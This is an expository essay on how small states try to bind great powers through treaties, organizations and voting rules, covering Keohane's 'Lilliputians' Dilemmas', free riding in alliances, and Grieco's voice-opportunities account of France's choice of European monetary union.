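# Small states binding great powers through international institutions and law

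## What small states, great powers and binding are

Small states cannot match great powers in force, so many try to restrain them with treaties, votes, courts and international organizations. Political scientists call this strategy binding. Its best-known cases come from Europe after 1945 and from the Americas. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that people could similarly restrain AI systems more capable than themselves.

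### Law without a world government

A person who wins a lawsuit in a well-run country can count on police and bailiffs to enforce the judgment. States have no such authority above them. The United Nations has no standing army, and any of the five permanent members of its Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a proposal to enforce a ruling. Political scientists call this condition anarchy. *The nature and sources of liberal international order* (Deudney and Ikenberry, 1999) uses the word to mean the lack of a central government that states can rely on for their security. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) points out that even the most extreme cases of anarchy have rules, above all the rules of sovereignty, which determine who may govern a territory.

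Sovereignty also makes states equal in law. The United Nations Charter lists the sovereign equality of its members as its first principle, and Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has one vote in the General Assembly, as India does. Every state can make treaties, send ambassadors and run its own affairs, and none is the legal superior of another, but this equal status does not give a state wealth or safety.

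The Greek historian Thucydides gave the classic account of what unequal power can mean for the weak. In 416 BC Athens demanded that Melos, a small neutral island, submit. When the Melians appealed to justice, the Athenian envoys answered that justice counts only between equals in power, while the strong do what they can and the weak put up with it. Melos refused, and the Athenians took the city, killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

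Long (2017), in *Small states, great power?*, treats the Athenian answer as the conventional wisdom about small states, and disputes it "to a point". War has become less one-sided. Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2017), in *Small State Foreign Policy*, cite research by Ivan Arreguín-Toft in which weaker sides did far worse than stronger ones in wars from 1800 to 1949, but better than them from 1950 on. One reason is that the weaker side often has more at stake and will commit more to winning. But outlasting an invader is a poor way to restrain a great power, and it does nothing about that power's tariffs or its dealings with third countries. Small states that want a say in these matters need another instrument.

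### Which states are small

The simplest test of whether a state is small is its population. Some scholars draw the line at 30 million people and most at 10 or 15 million. By Thorhallsson and Steinsson's count, more than half the members of the United Nations have fewer than 10 million. The test is easy to apply, but nobody has a good reason for choosing one threshold over another. Studies of "small states" have included countries as large as Turkey and Spain and as small as island microstates, and Long questions what Honduras, Lesotho, Singapore and Switzerland have in common.

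Other scholars measure size by resources such as territory, economic output and soldiers. Baldur Thorhallsson has proposed a longer list that includes administrative capacity, how outsiders see the state, and the ambitions of its leaders. This comes closer to what matters in a negotiation, but it still treats a state's weakness as the same in every dispute. Iceland has fewer people than many cities, but during the Second World War and the Cold War it held a position in the North Atlantic that Britain and the United States badly wanted, and they rewarded it well for its cooperation.

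A third approach defines smallness by relationship. Long adopts it, quoting the political scientist Toms Rostoks, for whom "relational weakness is the main characteristic of small states". On this view, a small state is the weaker side of an unequal relationship and cannot change that relationship by its own strength. Canada, with some 40 million people, counts as a larger state by every population test but is still small beside the United States. The relational definition suits the study of binding best, because particular states try to bind a particular stronger one. However, the same country can be small towards one neighbour and overbearing towards another, so the definition cannot produce a fixed list of small states. Researchers who want to make worldwide statistical comparisons usually have to return to a numerical definition.

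A great power is a state strong enough to have a large effect on the international system by acting alone. The political scientist Robert Keohane classified states by how much each could affect the system.

### Binding and the strategies it resembles

Binding a great power means restraining it through shared rules and organizations rather than opposing it with force. The great power has to take part in the arrangement, and the rules usually constrain the weaker members too.

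Much of the modern discussion goes back to a 1976 essay by the historian Paul Schroeder on the alliances of 1815 to 1945. Schroeder argued that governments used alliances to influence and restrain their allies, and not only to combine armies against a common enemy, as most people assume. When Bismarck allied Germany with Austria-Hungary in 1879, for example, he wanted some control over Austro-Hungarian policy in the Balkans, which might drag Germany into a war with Russia.

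In that case the stronger partner was restraining the weaker, and the same thing can happen inside organizations that small states regard as their protection. Anderson's *Weapon of Power, Matrix of Management* interprets the history of NATO, the alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European states founded in 1949, largely this way. American officials spoke frankly of a need to "contain" West Germany, and Washington threatened to withdraw its troops to get German cooperation on monetary policy. A State Department analysis of the mid-1960s described NATO as an available instrument of American political influence in Europe. Since a shared organization can restrain either side, one has to examine which members are restraining which.

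The political scientist Daniel Deudney named the mutual version of the practice co-binding. His historical model was the American Union of 1787 to 1861, which *The Philadelphian system* (Deudney 1995) describes as a structure between anarchy and hierarchy, or "negarchy", a word he coined. The structure was designed to protect against both war from other states and despotism at home. That design included an equal vote for every state in the Senate, which Delaware and other small states insisted on in 1787.

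Deudney then applied the idea to the West after 1945, working with Ikenberry. They define co-binding as the attempt by states to lock one another into institutions that constrain them all. If it works, members don't need to arm against each other. Their main example is again NATO, because it went well beyond a promise of mutual defence. Members planned their forces jointly, put troops under an international command and tried to make leaving difficult. The alliance answered the Soviet threat, but its keenest supporters also wanted it to tie the United States to Europe and to let West Germany rearm without frightening its neighbours. The European Coal and Steel Community did something similar in economics in the early 1950s, when France, West Germany and four other countries pooled the industries that any of them would have needed to prepare for war.

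Deudney and Ikenberry make a good case that the founders had restraint in mind. It is harder to say whether restraint held these institutions together, since the Soviet threat gave every member a second reason to stay throughout. West Germany was also still under Allied occupation when it joined the Coal and Steel Community. It was a former great power regaining its standing and had much to gain by accepting limits. A great power at its height may see the bargain differently.

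Small states have other ways to deal with a stronger one, and three of them are easy to confuse with binding.

- **Balancing** means building up strength against a threatening power, either by arming or by allying with others who fear it. France and Russia did this against Germany with their alliance of 1894.
- **Bandwagoning** means siding with the power that poses the threat. Argentina declared war on Germany and Japan in the last months of the Second World War mainly because Washington pressed it to.
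- **Sheltering** means accepting a protector and giving up some autonomy in return. Thorhallsson and Steinsson describe how the Dominican Republic ceded a good deal of its independence to the United States in exchange for economic benefits and security. It did not thereby acquire a rule that it could hold against Washington, as a state that binds a great power hopes to.

Scholars disagree about how to distinguish binding from similar strategies. Levick and Schulz (2020), in *Soft Balancing, Binding or Bandwagoning?*, classify the strategies by whether the weaker state feels threatened by the stronger one and whether the stronger one is a member of the arrangement. In their scheme, binding includes the great power and aims at mutual gain, and the weaker state does not feel threatened. Soft balancing, which works through diplomacy and institutions instead of armies, leaves the great power out.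 Their example is ALBA, the bloc of Latin American governments that Venezuela's president Hugo Chávez led in opposition to the United States.

Levick and Schulz then tested which strategy fits the Americas by examining whether and when 34 countries joined 74 treaties of the inter-American system adopted between 1946 and 2015. A country was 28 per cent more likely to join a treaty at any given time if the United States took part. Each one-point increase in the country's ideological distance from Washington, estimated from votes in the United Nations General Assembly, cut the likelihood by 26 per cent, and a recent American intervention in the region cut it by 24 per cent. None of these factors mattered in a comparison sample of 835 United Nations treaties. They conclude that states bind their friends and balance against threats.

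The result suggests that states are least willing to enter shared rules with a great power when they most need protection from it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use binding against a dangerous power. But it is limited evidence, because joining a treaty is far from restraining the United States with it, and distance in voting may reflect ordinary disagreement as much as fear. A definition of binding that rules out fear also fits postwar Europe badly, since France tied itself to Germany after three German invasions in seventy years. The broader definition, which depends only on whether states use shared rules or force, covers both cases.

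### Exit and voice

A state can be unhappy with an organization it belongs to. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman describes two active responses to discontent with an organization. A member can leave, which is exit, or stay and complain, which is voice. Hirschman defines voice broadly, as any attempt "to change, rather than to escape from, an objectionable state of affairs" (quoted in Heins 2020).

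Leaving and objecting affect each other. A member who might leave gets a better hearing, but one who has left can no longer object from inside, and those who stay are weaker for the loss. Hirschman had experienced this himself, as one of the young Jews who emigrated from Germany after Hitler took power. He later suspected that his interest in the subject really came from guilt about the weakened community they left behind.

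Between states, exit means leaving an organization or treaty, or credibly threatening to. Exit can be partial. In 1966 Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated military command but kept it in the alliance, which had to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels. Few small states could disrupt an organization that much by leaving. Iceland could, because it had an air base that NATO needed, and it threatened to leave during its fishing disputes with Britain in the 1970s. A small state without such an asset depends much more on voice, and so on whether the organization's rules give it a say.

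### How much law there is in a rule

International rules range from vague declarations to treaties with their own courts. Abbott and colleagues call this difference legalization and measure it on three dimensions. Obligation means that a rule is legally binding, so other states can judge conduct under it by the general rules and procedures of international law. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that states have given a third party, such as a court, authority to interpret and apply the rule, and perhaps to make further rules. All three are matters of degree and can vary independently.

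The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, was strong on obligation, precision and delegation when Abbott and colleagues wrote in 2000. It bound members legally and in detail, and they could take disputes to panels and then to an appeals tribunal. Delegation has since weakened because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and from December 2019 the tribunal could no longer hear appeals. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which states from both sides of the Cold War agreed on principles for security and human rights in Europe, is a weak example. It was fairly precise, but its signatories expressly made it not legally binding and delegated little authority. Many agreements lie in between. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise but gives almost no power to a third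 party. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union followed the same pattern, so great powers seem more willing to let outsiders rule on patents than on nuclear weapons.

Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition of legalization so that researchers could ask whether more legalized rules work better. "Binding" can therefore mean either legally obligatory or effective in restraining a state, and the two are easy to confuse. A treaty can be legally binding but restrain a great power very little, while a declaration with no legal force may embarrass a government into changing course.

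### What realists and institutionalists expect

Two schools of thought disagree about how far institutions and law can bind great powers. Realists, whose most systematic modern theorist was Kenneth Waltz, argue that under anarchy nobody will come to a state's rescue, so each must rely on its own strength, and rules last only as long as they suit the states strong enough to break them. Institutionalists such as Keohane accept that states are self-interested and that no world government exists, but they expect rules to change how states behave. Regular procedures make bargaining easier and cheating more visible, and a state that breaks its word will have to deal with the same partners again.

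Realist theories of the balance of power implied that NATO would weaken once the end of the Cold War removed the Soviet threat, while Deudney and Ikenberry expected the ties among its members to last. The alliance grew from 16 members in 1990 to 32 in 2024. This counts against the simplest realist forecast, but it does not show that NATO restrains the United States. An organization can also last because it is useful to its strongest member, as Anderson thinks NATO is. Many realists would also say that no institution can restrain a powerful state once the stakes are high enough. Deciding between these views requires cases in which a great power followed a rule that it had both the strength and a good reason to break.

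## Keohane's essay on the dilemmas of small states

In *Lilliputians' Dilemmas*, Keohane (1969) reviewed four recent books on alliances and weak states for the journal *International Organization*. He also proposed a new way to classify states and a reason why small ones value international organizations. The title refers to Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*, in which the tiny people of Lilliput tie a shipwrecked giant to the ground while he sleeps. Keohane took the idea from *Gulliver's Troubles*, Stanley Hoffmann's 1968 book on American foreign policy, which he called an excellent example of "giant study". He wanted political scientists to study small states too.

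### The four books

Two of the authors, Robert Osgood in *Alliances and American Foreign Policy* and Liska (1968) in *Alliances and the third world*, wrote about alliances mainly from the stronger members' point of view. Both counted control over allies among the purposes of an alliance, as Paul Schroeder would a few years later.

David Vital and Robert Rothstein wrote about small states. Vital's *The Inequality of States* (1967) examined how a small state fares without allies and concluded that it could rarely be truly independent. As Long notes, Keohane objected that Vital had reduced independent foreign policy to something close to an ideal type, in which an unaligned small state acts alone. Few governments behave like that. Belgium, Denmark and Norway belonged to NATO, and most former colonies joined the United Nations soon after independence. Vital left out alliances and organizations,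 the main means by which a weak state might affect a strong one.

Vital also set population limits for small states: 10 to 15 million people for economically advanced countries and 20 to 30 million for underdeveloped ones. Keohane rejected these limits. Sweijs (2010), in *The Role of Small Powers in the Outbreak of Great Power War*, gives a good reason to do so: the Dutch Republic was a great power in the seventeenth century despite its small population.

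Rothstein (1968), in *Alliances and Small Powers*, instead defined small powers by what governments recognize about themselves. A small power recognizes that it "cannot obtain security primarily by use of its own capabilities" and must rely on others, and other states recognize this as well (quoted in Choi 1995, *Small States and the Balance of Power*). The definition explains why small states look for allies, but it covers too many countries. West Germany in 1969 had about 60 million people and one of the world's largest economies, yet it relied on American troops and nuclear weapons for its defence. Scheldrup (2014), in *Lilliputian Choice*, also criticizes the definition as too broad.

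### Four classes of state

Keohane's own classification also depends on what leaders think, but about influence rather than security. He sorted states by how much their leaders believe they can affect the international system (the overall pattern of power, alliances and rules among states).

| Class | Role in the system | What its leaders believe |
|---|---|---|
| Great power | System-determining | Alone, it can have a large and perhaps decisive effect |
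| Secondary power | System-influencing | Alone, it can have some effect, though never a decisive one |
| Middle power | System-affecting | It can do little alone, but can have an effect in a small group or through an international institution |
| Small power | System-ineffectual | It can have no significant effect, either alone or in a small group |

Sweden is an easy case. It had about 8 million people in 1969, so Vital would have called it small. But Swedish governments supplied the United Nations with peacekeepers and mediators, and in 1968 they proposed what became its first major conference on the environment. They evidently thought they could achieve something through institutions. Youde (2014), in *Stuck in the Middle with Who?*, lists Sweden, Australia, Canada and Norway as the four states that scholars most readily agree are middle powers.

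Singapore is harder to classify. Its leaders have told their citizens since independence in 1965 that a small country must take the world as it finds it, which would put Singapore in the lowest class. But they helped found the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 1967, and a Singaporean diplomat, Tommy Koh, presided over the last stage of the negotiations on the law of the sea. In 2017 Kishore Mahbubani, Singapore's former ambassador to the United Nations, wrote that small states must behave like small states, and a serving minister and another former ambassador sharply disagreed in public. A researcher classifying Singapore must therefore decide whose belief counts.

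Malta had only about 300,000 people in 1967, when its ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the United Nations treat the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. Other governments took up the idea and wrote it into the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982. On this issue at least, a microstate did what Keohane expected of a middle power. It also had a middle power's limits, since the United States refused to join the convention and industrial countries secured changes to its seabed rules in 1994.

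### Whether the definition is circular

Defining a state's size by its leaders' beliefs can make a researcher's argument circular. If someone calls Sweden a middle power because it works through the United Nations, it explains nothing to add that Sweden works through the United Nations because it is a middle power. Wood, in *Middle Powers in the International System*, warned in 1986 that identifying middle powers by their conduct can lead to "loose and circular reasoning". Wood ranked countries by gross national product instead, and Sweden still came thirteenth on the list of middle powers.

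Keohane's definition is not circular in itself, because a belief differs from the conduct it may produce. A historian can look for the belief in cabinet papers and then check whether the government acted on it. This would be worth doing for Qatar and Kuwait, two rich Gulf monarchies with similar resources. Scheldrup found Qatar far more active abroad than Kuwait, and attributed this to its rulers' confidence in their stability at home and their uncertainty about the outside world. A definition based on resources would put the two countries in the same class despite this difference.

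A more serious difficulty is that leaders can be wrong. In 1940 Mussolini thought Italy could remake the Mediterranean, but the Greek army drove back his invasion within weeks. A change of government can also change a country's class quickly. Youde points out that South Africa under Nelson Mandela tried to mediate other countries' disputes, but the next two presidents showed less interest.

Later writers have often left leaders' beliefs out of Keohane's definition without saying so. Sweijs writes that Keohane's small-state leaders "realise" that they have no significant impact, which assumes that they are right. Elman (1995), in *The Foreign Policies of Small States*, cites Keohane for a definition based on a state's capacity to threaten a great power or to resist its attack. Both belief and capacity matter for the study of binding, because a government will not campaign for a rule it thinks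 is useless, and its confidence in a rule is not enough to make a great power obey it.

### Why small states value organizations

Small states use international organizations heavily, even when their leaders believe that their country cannot change the system and it has only one vote among more than a hundred in an assembly. Maurice East's study of foreign policy between 1959 and 1968, as described by Scheldrup, found that small states took a larger share of their actions jointly with others than large states did, and aimed a larger share at whole organizations. Rothstein attributed the appeal of organizations to the equal treatment and security they can offer. Keohane added that small states can use organizations together to promote attitudes and doctrines that favour their survival. No single member has much effect, but over time the members may change what governments generally regard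 as proper conduct.

Keohane's example was the debate on nonintervention at the General Assembly's twentieth session, in 1965. The Assembly voted 109 to none, with only Britain abstaining, to declare that no state has the right to intervene in another's affairs for any reason whatever. Keohane called such resolutions "collective dogma creation" and linked them to what the political scientist Inis Claude had called "collective legitimization". Claude meant that governments use votes in the United Nations to approve or condemn one another's claims and policies, and that they care enough about the verdict to compete for it. A general doctrine also gives members a standard for later cases.

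The great powers' conduct before and after that vote shows how little a doctrine may restrain them. The United States voted for the declaration eight months after landing troops in the Dominican Republic, but said it considered the text a political statement, not law. The Soviet Union, which had put the subject on the agenda, invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. Soviet leaders said that Czechoslovak officials had invited them in. As Youde observes, states that break a norm tend to justify themselves by referring to it. Having to justify an invasion is a burden on the invader, but it did not protect Czechoslovakia.

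Doctrines have had more effect where great powers were already making concessions. In 1960 the Assembly called for an end to colonial rule by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, and Portugal found it increasingly hard to defend its African empire in public. But Britain and France had by then decided to leave most of their colonies, so the declaration was not the only cause of decolonization. Developing countries later tried the same method on the world economy, seeking to move more decisions to bodies in which each country had one vote. In 1986 Wood described the result as deadlock, because rich countries benefited from the existing arrangements and poor countries had few ways to force a change.

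This pattern goes back to the founding of the United Nations. McLay, a former New Zealand ambassador to the UN, credits small countries with influencing its Charter in 1945, when human rights gained much more prominence, but the permanent members kept their veto.

### Free riding

Small states that want to promote a doctrine together must get one another to contribute, and Keohane drew on the economist Mancur Olson to explain why this is hard. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson considered goods that every member of a group enjoys whether or not it helped provide them. Each member is better off if the others provide them, and in a large group one member's contribution makes no visible difference. Members therefore tend to contribute too little unless someone compels them or rewards them separately for contributing. Keohane's small powers face this problem because they can affect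 the system only in groups so large that no one member matters much.

Olson and Richard Zeckhauser applied the idea to alliances in 1966. An ally that deters an attack protects all the members, so a small ally can rely on the defence a large one has already bought. Suppose one large ally and five small ones face a common enemy, and each unit of defence costs 10. The large ally values the first five units at 40, 30, 20, 12 and 8. Each small ally has a tenth as much to protect, so it values the same units at 4, 3, 2, 1.2 and 0.8.

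No small ally will pay 10 for a unit. The large ally buys four units and stops, because the fifth is worth only 8 to it. It pays the whole cost of 40 and receives 102 in benefits, while each small ally receives 10.2 and pays nothing. The alliance also ends up with too little defence, since the fifth unit would have cost 10 and been worth 12 to the six members together.

NATO members' defence spending roughly fitted the model. In 1964 the United States spent about 9 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg less than 2 per cent. Portugal was an exception, a poor country with a heavy military burden, but it was fighting wars in Africa to keep its colonies, with little help from its allies. The model also leaves out what the large ally may gain. If American spending brought influence over the allies' policies, as Anderson argues, the small members were accepting that influence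 in return for protection.

Free riding helps small states inside an alliance, but it hurts them when they try to restrain a great power. Suppose twenty small states would each gain 4 from a rule against intervention, and winning and upholding the rule requires a sacrifice of 10. Together they would gain 80, but none will make that sacrifice alone, and the great power is unlikely to make it to restrain itself. If the sacrifice falls to 3, one determined government may make it. Proposing a resolution takes similarly little effort, and Malta could do it with one able ambassador. An embargo against a great power that breaks the rule requires a large sacrifice, and every small state has a reason to leave it to the others. Small states should therefore find it much easier to declare a rule than to enforce one.

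### Protection or independence

The dilemmas in the essay's title include the older one of whether to join an alliance. A small state gives up some autonomy by joining, but it may face an attack alone if it stays out. Nonalignment, the refusal to join either side in the Cold War, was the fashionable answer in the 1960s, and the literature Keohane cited ranged from enthusiastic to sharply critical. Cambodia shows the policy's benefits and limits. Prince Sihanouk took aid from both the communist powers and the United States, but he could not keep Vietnamese troops or American bombers out of the country.

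Choi points out that small states have the most room to manoeuvre when great powers compete for their support, but that this is also when they are in most danger of being caught in a war. If the great powers settle their differences, they may do so at the small state's expense. Persia could play Britain against Russia until 1907, when the two agreed to divide it into spheres of influence with a neutral zone between them. So a small state has reason to want rules that bind great powers even when those powers are at peace with one another.

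### The influence of small allies

Keohane admitted in a footnote that he might be overemphasizing small states' influence on great powers, because he was working on a study of it and authors tend to think their own questions important. That study led to a 1971 article in *Foreign Policy*, "The Big Influence of Small Allies". Long calls it more bilateral than the earlier essay, since it examined how particular allies dealt with the United States. Keohane described three ways for an ally to gain influence. It could bargain with the American government as a whole, work with one part of it, such as a military service that wanted a base on the ally's territory, or appeal to American public opinion and private groups.

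Portugal hosted an American base in the Azores. In 1961 the Kennedy administration voted against Portugal at the United Nations over its rule in Angola. The agreement on the base was due to expire at the end of 1962, and American military leaders considered the islands essential. Portugal let the agreement lapse but allowed the Americans to stay without a new one. This left them dependent on Portugal's goodwill, and Washington softened its position on Angola.

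Portugal had real influence over a great power because it owned something the United States wanted and exploited divisions among American officials, not because of any shared rule. It used that influence to weaken the pressure newer states were applying through the General Assembly. A small ally's success may do nothing for other small states, and in this case it harmed the people of Angola.

### What Keohane claimed about binding

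The best-known line of the 1969 essay, which Long (2017) quotes in full in *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship*, comes at the end and says that if Lilliputians "can tie up Gulliver, or make him do their fighting for ...", scholars must study them as carefully as the giant. Only tying him up resembles binding. Portugal and the other small allies in the 1971 article mostly did something closer to making him fight for them, by getting the United States to give them support that it might have withheld. The line is also conditional. Keohane was asking for research and had not shown that small states could tie up a great power.

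Keohane's argument about organizations is also limited. Promoting favourable attitudes may make intervention harder to justify, but it gives a small state no procedure for stopping an intervention. In another footnote, Keohane observed that great powers can often use international organizations to serve their own policies, whether they want to be involved in a region or to withdraw from it. Thorhallsson and Steinsson go further, writing that small states prefer multilateral organizations partly because these organizations constrain large states.

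Scholars have nonetheless treated the essay as a founding text. Ingebritsen, Neumann and colleagues reprinted it in *Small States in International Relations* among the field's "defining contributions", next to an extract from Vital's book. Long finds that scholars of middle and rising powers later used similar four-part divisions, but that political scientists outside the study of small states largely ignored the appeal to study Lilliputians. According to Sweijs, Peter Baehr raised a more basic objection in 1975, concluding that a category covering so many states is of little use for analysis. The category of middle powers has fared better. *The Middle Power Moment* (Patrick, 2026) describes a stream of conferences and articles on what these states might do now that the United States has given up managing the international order.

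Keohane later became a leading defender of institutionalist theory, which Keohane and Martin (1995) defended against the realist John Mearsheimer. In 1969 he had not yet worked out how membership in an institution changes a great power's calculations. Swift's story is a useful corrective because the ropes are only a small part of it. The Lilliputians soon release Gulliver after he swears to obey a list of conditions, and they feed him at great expense. By the time the court turns against him, they have no physical hold on him. He considers destroying the capital with stones, but he remembers his oath and the emperor's favours, and leaves for the neighbouring island.

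## The voice-opportunities thesis and Europe's monetary union

In December 1991 the leaders of the European Community's twelve members met at Maastricht and agreed on a path to a single currency. France had pressed hard for it, although it meant closer ties with a newly reunified Germany of 80 million people. The political scientist Joseph Grieco explained this choice in two articles, *The Maastricht Treaty, Economic and Monetary Union and the neo-realist research programme* (1995) and *State interests and institutional rule trajectories* (1996). He argued that weaker states enter such arrangements to gain a say in what the stronger one does. His voice-opportunities thesis concerns the kind of procedure missing from Keohane's 1969 essay.

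### The puzzle for realists

Grieco, himself a realist, had argued in the 1980s that states hold back from cooperation when a partner stands to gain more, because the partner may later use that advantage against them. By this reasoning France should have been wary of Germany in 1990, and Waltz's theory implied that France would balance against it. France had the means to do so, with nuclear weapons and a possible ally in Britain. Margaret Thatcher met François Mitterrand in December 1989 and January 1990, hoping to slow German unification. Mitterrand shared some of her fears, but he spent that winter pressing the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, for a firm date to begin negotiating a monetary union.

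Critics saw such behaviour as evidence against neorealism, Waltz's version of realism, which explains what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them. Collard-Wexler (2006) argues that the breadth and depth of European integration contradict neorealism's predictions about sustained cooperation and relative gains.

Grieco considered whether the theory could be saved by treating monetary union as joint European balancing against the United States, but found that this did not fit Germany, whose participation was essential. American policy may still have pushed the Europeans together. *Systemic Conflict and Regional Monetary Integration* (1998) argues that disturbances in American policy spread through the international monetary system and gave European governments compelling reasons to cooperate on exchange rates. When investors fled the dollar, for example, they tended to buy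 German marks, which drove the mark up against the franc and the lira. This helps explain why governments wanted to cooperate, but not why they chose a central bank in which each country's governor had a vote.

### The argument in steps

Grieco's thesis is about the rules states seek once they have decided to cooperate. It can be stated as four premises and a conclusion.

1. States share an interest in cooperating on some matter and negotiate rules for doing so.
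2. The partners are unequal, so a stronger one may come to dominate the others through the arrangement.
3. Rules can reduce this danger if they give weaker partners an effective say.
4. Some of the weaker partners have enough influence to affect which rules the negotiators adopt.

According to the voice-opportunities thesis, weaker but still influential partners will seek rules that let them state their interests and affect decisions, to prevent or at least lessen domination by the stronger partners.

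Grieco took the idea of voice from Hirschman, and noted that Paul Schroeder had found the same concern among weaker members of military alliances. He counted voice as "effective" only if the weaker partners' views regularly change what the arrangement does, so the right to speak at a meeting would not be enough. His conclusion is only about what such states will seek, so it could still hold if they failed to get their rules, or got them and found them useless.

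France counts as a small state in this argument only by the relational definition, and only in monetary matters, whatever influence its army or Security Council seat gave it elsewhere.

### How Germany's central bank set policy for others

The European Monetary System, which began in March 1979, was meant to keep exchange rates stable. Britain had tried to hold back the plan. *The change of tide in political cooperation* (Schneider and Cederman 1994) recounts how France and Germany responded by threatening to go ahead without Britain, which stayed out of the exchange-rate mechanism.

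Each participating currency had a central rate against every other, and most could move 2.25 per cent to either side of it. If the franc fell to its limit against the mark, both countries' central banks had to buy francs and sell marks. The burden was formally equal, but the Bank of France had a limited stock of marks, while the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, could create as many as it liked. The Bundesbank could then withdraw the extra marks from German banks and keep its interest rates where it wanted them, whereas the French had to raise theirs or devalue.

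A country could need very high interest rates to keep investors from selling its currency when they expected it to fall. Suppose German interest rates are 5 per cent a year and investors are sure that the franc will lose 3 per cent of its value against the mark within three months. Marks will earn them 1.25 per cent over that time, so they will hold francs only if francs pay about 4.25 per cent, or 17 per cent a year. Controls on moving money abroad reduced this pressure in the early 1980s, but France and most of its partners had removed them by July 1990.

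Mitterrand had little freedom to set France's economic policy after he became president in 1981. His government raised spending to reduce unemployment while Germany was fighting inflation, and it had to devalue the franc three times in eighteen months. In March 1983 he chose austerity over leaving the European Monetary System. Grieco cites the economists George Alogoskoufis and Christopher Martin, who thought German dislike of inflation and deficits "may well have been the ultimate external constraint on European unemployment".

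The same economists also noted that Germany's European partners did not urge it to expand its economy at the Group of Seven summits from 1982 to 1984, which fits the premise of domination less well. The partners had high inflation to bring down, and the tie to the mark gave them an excuse for unpopular measures. Their complaints grew after inflation had fallen. In January 1988 the French finance minister, Édouard Balladur, objected that the system spared countries with overly restrictive policies from having to adjust, and he was understood to mean Germany.

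German unification made the problem worse. The Bundesbank raised interest rates to contain the inflation that followed, including once nine days after the Maastricht summit ended. France had lower inflation than Germany in 1992, but it had to keep its rates high enough to maintain the franc's value against the mark. That September, speculators forced Italy out of the mechanism, along with Britain, which had joined in 1990.

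Governments could at least devalue under this system, because its rules explicitly allowed periodic changes in exchange rates (Gruber 2005, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*). A single currency would remove that option, so France was giving up a partial exit in return for a share in the decisions.

### A vote for each governor

The Maastricht Treaty created a European Central Bank whose Governing Council consists of up to six board members and the governor of each participating country's central bank. Article 10 of the bank's statute gave each council member one vote on monetary policy, although governors have taken turns to vote since 2015. No French official had ever had a vote in the Bundesbank's council, but the French governor's vote in the Governing Council counted for as much as the German governor's, as one would expect from Grieco's thesis.

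Article 7 complicates the case, because it forbids the governors to take instructions from their governments. A French governor must be free to vote against the French finance minister's wishes. The clearer change was that the new bank had to set interest rates for the whole currency area, whereas the Bundesbank had set them for Germany. In 2003 German inflation was about 1 per cent and Irish inflation about 4 per cent, and the common interest rate of 2 per cent was probably too high for Germany and certainly too low for Ireland.

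The origin of the voting rule is also awkward for Grieco's thesis. Good Authority, a political science website, reports what the historian Harold James found in the archives of the central bankers who planned the union. In 1988 Karl-Otto Pöhl, the president of the Bundesbank, described a European council without weighted votes, drawing on his own bank's practice. Germany's regional central banks sat on the Bundesbank's council, and larger regions got no extra votes. The committee of central bank governors accepted the principle in 1990, after rejecting a more political plan from the European Commission. By then the Bundesbank had come to trust the other central banks to care about inflation.

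The central banker of Germany, the strongest partner, proposed the rule that Grieco presented as a gain for the weaker ones. France may have wanted it too, but the finished treaty is not evidence that the weaker states had to fight for it. James thinks the governors' habit of seeking consensus generally gave German interests more voice in the council.

### Economic and domestic explanations

Other scholars thought that France and its partners wanted a single currency mostly for domestic reasons. Wayne Sandholtz argued in 1993 that governments had come to value low inflation during the 1980s and saw monetary union as a way to make it last. A finance minister can abandon a promise of low inflation before an election, but this is much harder when an independent bank in another country controls monetary policy. Sandholtz included Grieco's motive, the wish for a say in monetary policy, as one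 of several.

Andrew Moravcsik's explanation leaves less room for the voice-opportunities thesis. *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe* (Moravcsik 2018) restates it in three steps. Domestic interests, chiefly economic ones, determine what each government wants. The governments that need an agreement least get the most favourable terms. Governments then create common institutions to make their promises to one another credible. On this account, German exporters wanted to stop the mark from rising against their customers' currencies, and France wanted the lower interest rates that would follow once investors no longer feared a devaluation.

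Grieco replied that such arguments do not explain the timing or the form of the union. In June 1988, governments appointed the committee that planned the union, two years before most of them had to lift their capital controls. Grieco noted that even Sandholtz found this timing a poor fit with some writers' claim that governments needed a common monetary policy because they had freed the movement of capital. Britain had also proposed other ways to deepen monetary cooperation, including its 1990 "hard ecu" plan, which would have added a common currency alongside the national ones and left the Bundesbank in charge of the mark. Governments that wanted only easier trade and stable prices had no obvious reason to dismiss this plan.

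Grieco's stronger argument concerns the form of the union. French negotiators asked for an "economic government" alongside the central bank, though an independent bank should have been enough if France had only wanted to borrow German discipline. Before France's referendum on the treaty in September 1992, Mitterrand said on television that elected leaders would decide economic policy and the central bankers would carry it out. The treaty did not provide for this, but his promise shows what kind of say he thought French voters wanted. They approved the treaty with 51 per cent of the vote.

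Britain's conduct, however, supports Moravcsik. Britain was as weak against the Bundesbank as France was, and the humiliation of 1992 gave it a strong motive to seek a vote, but it kept its right to stay out. Grieco can rightly answer that his thesis applies only where states share an interest in cooperating, but he then needs another theory to explain why France had that interest and Britain did not.

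In foreign policy, unlike in monetary policy, France was stronger than Germany, which had no nuclear weapons and no permanent seat on the Security Council. Wagner, in *Foreign Policy Capacities and State Preferences on CFSP*, describes how France opposed any involvement of the Community's supranational bodies when members began to coordinate their foreign policies in 1970. Germany made more majority voting a priority in the negotiations of 1996 and 1997. Each country thus favoured stronger common rules where the other was stronger. This pattern fits Grieco's thesis but does not prove it, because German governments had favoured European integration in most fields for decades.

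### What Germany wrote into the rules

A vote gives a state less influence if another state has already set the limits on what can be decided. Schoeller (2021), in *Centrifugal forces in a hegemonic environment*, traces nearly all the main rules of the monetary union to German demands. They include the tests a country must pass to join, the priority given to price stability, the central bank's independence, the ban on it financing governments and the ban on bailouts between members. The central bank was also placed in Frankfurt, the Bundesbank's home city.

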